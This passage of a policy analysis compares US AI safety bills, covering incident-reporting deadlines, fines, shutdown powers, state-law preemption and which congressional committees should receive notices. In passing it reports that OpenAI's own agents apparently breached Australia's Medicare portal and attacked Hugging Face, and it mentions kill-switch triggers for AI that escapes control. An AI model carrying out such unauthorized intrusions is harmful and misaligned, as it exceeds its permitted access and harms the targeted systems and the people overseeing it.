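OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how much the bills' deadlines differ. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company told the Australian agency on 10 September. If each bill had covered the breach, the clock had started on 12 August, and OpenAI had told American officials on the same day as the Australians, the notice would have come 29 days after the clock started.

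- The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 15 August, so OpenAI would have been 26 days late.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would have required one by 27 August, so OpenAI would have been 14 days late.
- Warner's ordinary 30-day limit would have expired on 11 September, so OpenAI would have met it with a day to spare.

A 30-day limit would have allowed a delay that OpenAI later admitted was too long, unless the board treated the breach as an imminent threat to national security.

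A short deadline also has limits, because the reporting period cannot start before the company notices something. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a company could not wait until it had finished investigating to report, but OpenAI would not have recognised the message board any sooner.

### What happens if nobody responds

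In all four proposals, the company can proceed if the government does nothing, so a busy or understaffed board would let models through by default. Committee holds on arms sales and Virginia's incentive reviews worked the opposite way, because inaction blocked a deal.

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need the approval of Congress, so inaction by Congress would block them. But a vote every ten years is a blunt check on models that companies release every few months, and members would be reluctant to close a major employer over one release.

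The companies themselves would face fairly small fines for staying silent. In the Medicare example, a 26-day delay would cost at most $26 million under the FRONTIER Act, and a 14-day delay would cost at most $28 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so the fine under that act would be at most about a quarter of 1 per cent of its spending. A company that expected to escape detection half the time might treat the fine as a minor cost.

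The fines for defying an emergency order are much higher, at up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who have opted in can also sue over a missing report, which matters if the president sides with the company and the US attorney general is unwilling to act.

### GPT-6 Astra under a 45-day rule

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If Warner's bill had been law, the board would have needed access by 20 July.

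OpenAI found that day that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The public knew there had been an intrusion, but not who was behind it. OpenAI's statement the next day attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). A board that received Astra on 20 July would therefore have started its tests before OpenAI published its first account of the incident.

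Much of the important information came out during the 45 days. On 7 August, day 18, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk. METR published its report on the agents' behavior on day 37, eight days before the launch. Outside researchers identified more of the sites involved only after Astra's release. So 45 days would have been long enough for the board to learn about Astra's abilities, but a little too short for it to learn the full extent of the breach.

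The voluntary review allows up to 30 days, so a review ending at the launch could have begun no earlier than 4 August. Warner's rule would have added 15 days, including the week Altman visited Washington. If the law had also required notice to committee leaders, they could have told the senators Altman met that the government had the model and when OpenAI planned to launch it. The senators could then have asked for specific conditions, and the company would have had five weeks to meet them.

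Astra would also have changed during the board's testing, because OpenAI changed its safeguards between July and September. If every change restarted the 45 days, a company that found a flaw in the last week would have a reason not to fix it. If changes never restarted the 45 days, a company could submit a weak early version and keep training it. A sensible rule would restart the period for further training that adds dangerous abilities, but not for extra safeguards. The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar problem to Commerce, which would have to define "substantial modification".

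### Too much power in one place

Cruz told the Senate that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also objected to legislating hastily. Warner had described the bill as already "pared down as possible". Warner's co-sponsor, Brian Schatz, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves if it lowered their share price. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address Cruz's concern about who would hold the power.

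The executive already has much of this power and uses it with few limits, as Anthropic found in June. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, though officials might still try to use other grounds, such as export controls.

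Anthropic's draft is closer to what Cruz wants because a judge would decide before a model is suspended. It would also bar any other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has reason to want that rule, since it lost its best models for nineteen days. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, as calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

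Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department can bring a case, so a judge could protect a company from an overeager official but could do little if the department chose to ignore a dangerous model. Legislators who think the administration is too close to the industry would still have to persuade the secretary to go to court.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use shutdown powers, what they would shut off and on what grounds. The AI Kill Switch Act answers some of this by naming the official and requiring proportionate orders, which could start with a limit on one ability. But its triggers include an AI system that pursues a goal its developer never intended, which, read literally, could cover a minor malfunction as well as an attempt to escape control.

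### Delay and the minimum standard

Warner's 45-day wait is three days longer than the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial. It would add less than 45 days to a release if the board tested the model during the company's own final checks. The wait would also do less to hurt a company's position against its American rivals, because they would all face it too, but Chinese developers would not, which is why Cruz stresses the race with China.

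Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. This could well happen with notification, since a company that has sent the right form can say it has done its duty. But companies would still worry about lawsuits and customers, and even a low minimum is an improvement for any developer that currently does less.

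To avoid setting a fixed minimum, the FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers, who can update their methods as models change. Policy Gradients, a site run by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for this and for letting Commerce intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that also supports the bill, considers that limit on Commerce a weakness and wants officials to be able to make companies close known gaps earlier.

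Trahan's November outline moves towards Fathom's view by letting officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. I think this is the most useful change for legislators. A secretary is much more likely to order a better filter than to shut down a model worth billions, so a committee chair who asks for such an order makes a more credible threat.

### The fight over state laws

Cruz also wants a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules. California, New York and Illinois already require some developers to report incidents, and companies would rather follow one national standard. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. In the same week, Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*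 that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

The override has critics in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling it a "non-starter". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet, but thought the override would make the draft do more harm than good.

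Legislators have a practical reason to share this concern. If Congress cancelled the states' reporting rules and Commerce kept the federal reports confidential, outsiders could end up knowing less than they do now. The November outline would instead keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. Industry may not accept this change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group still argued for one standard in all fifty states.

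### When notice becomes paperwork

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would produce at least seven routine documents a year: four summaries on internal use, two verifiers' assessments and one audit. Each would also publish a report on every new or substantially changed model. Five such developers would produce at least 35 routine documents a year, not counting reports on models or incidents.

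Lawyers soon learn which phrases satisfy an agency. In the chip licence records that Brian Mast published, every application listed the risk of diversion as "low", so officials could not use the rating to tell safe sales from risky ones. A company facing daily fines may also report every minor fault to protect itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly been investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Reporting even one in a hundred would send officials hundreds of reports, and they might miss the serious ones.

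A notice is most useful when it reaches someone who has time to read it and can act on it. To keep the number manageable, committees could receive only the notices that record a new dangerous ability, a failed safeguard or a change of launch date, while the rest stay with Commerce.

### A vote the president can veto

None of the four proposals gives Congress a vote on a particular model. Even if one did, the president could veto the result, as is true of the vote on chip licences in the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

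Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. With every member voting, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. They would have to win that support within 45 days, for a vote against a specific American product.

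A company with the president's support could therefore expect to survive such a vote. A chair would use the 45 days mainly for existing informal methods: calling the company, asking Commerce to set conditions, scheduling a hearing or threatening a subpoena. Under the law, the chair would know when to start, but the company would still give way only if it took the threat seriously.

### Which committee should receive the notices

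AI falls under so many committees that it is not obvious who in Congress should get a notice. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the broader package behind the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Its authors split it up, and the safety provisions went to Energy and Commerce. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December.

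Some members want a single body for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a House select committee. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

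Those leaders have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but their objection has merit. A select committee has only the powers its chamber gives it. If it could not write laws or issue subpoenas, companies could brief it, say they had informed Congress, and ignore its objections. The existing chairs can threaten things companies and officials care about, such as the Commerce Department's budget.

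On the other hand, a single committee could hire engineers and follow one model from its first tests to its release, which eight committees are unlikely to do. Companies would also find it harder to reply that a chair lacks jurisdiction. The intelligence committees are a reasonable precedent, since the Senate created its own in 1976 to handle a subject too secret and technical for occasional attention.

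Congress could pass a duty to notify before settling this. A bill could name the chairs and ranking members of Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce as recipients, following the practice for arms sales, where notices go to their counterparts on the two foreign affairs committees. It could also let recipients share each notice with cleared technical staff. If Congress later creates an AI committee, it could add that committee's leaders as recipients.
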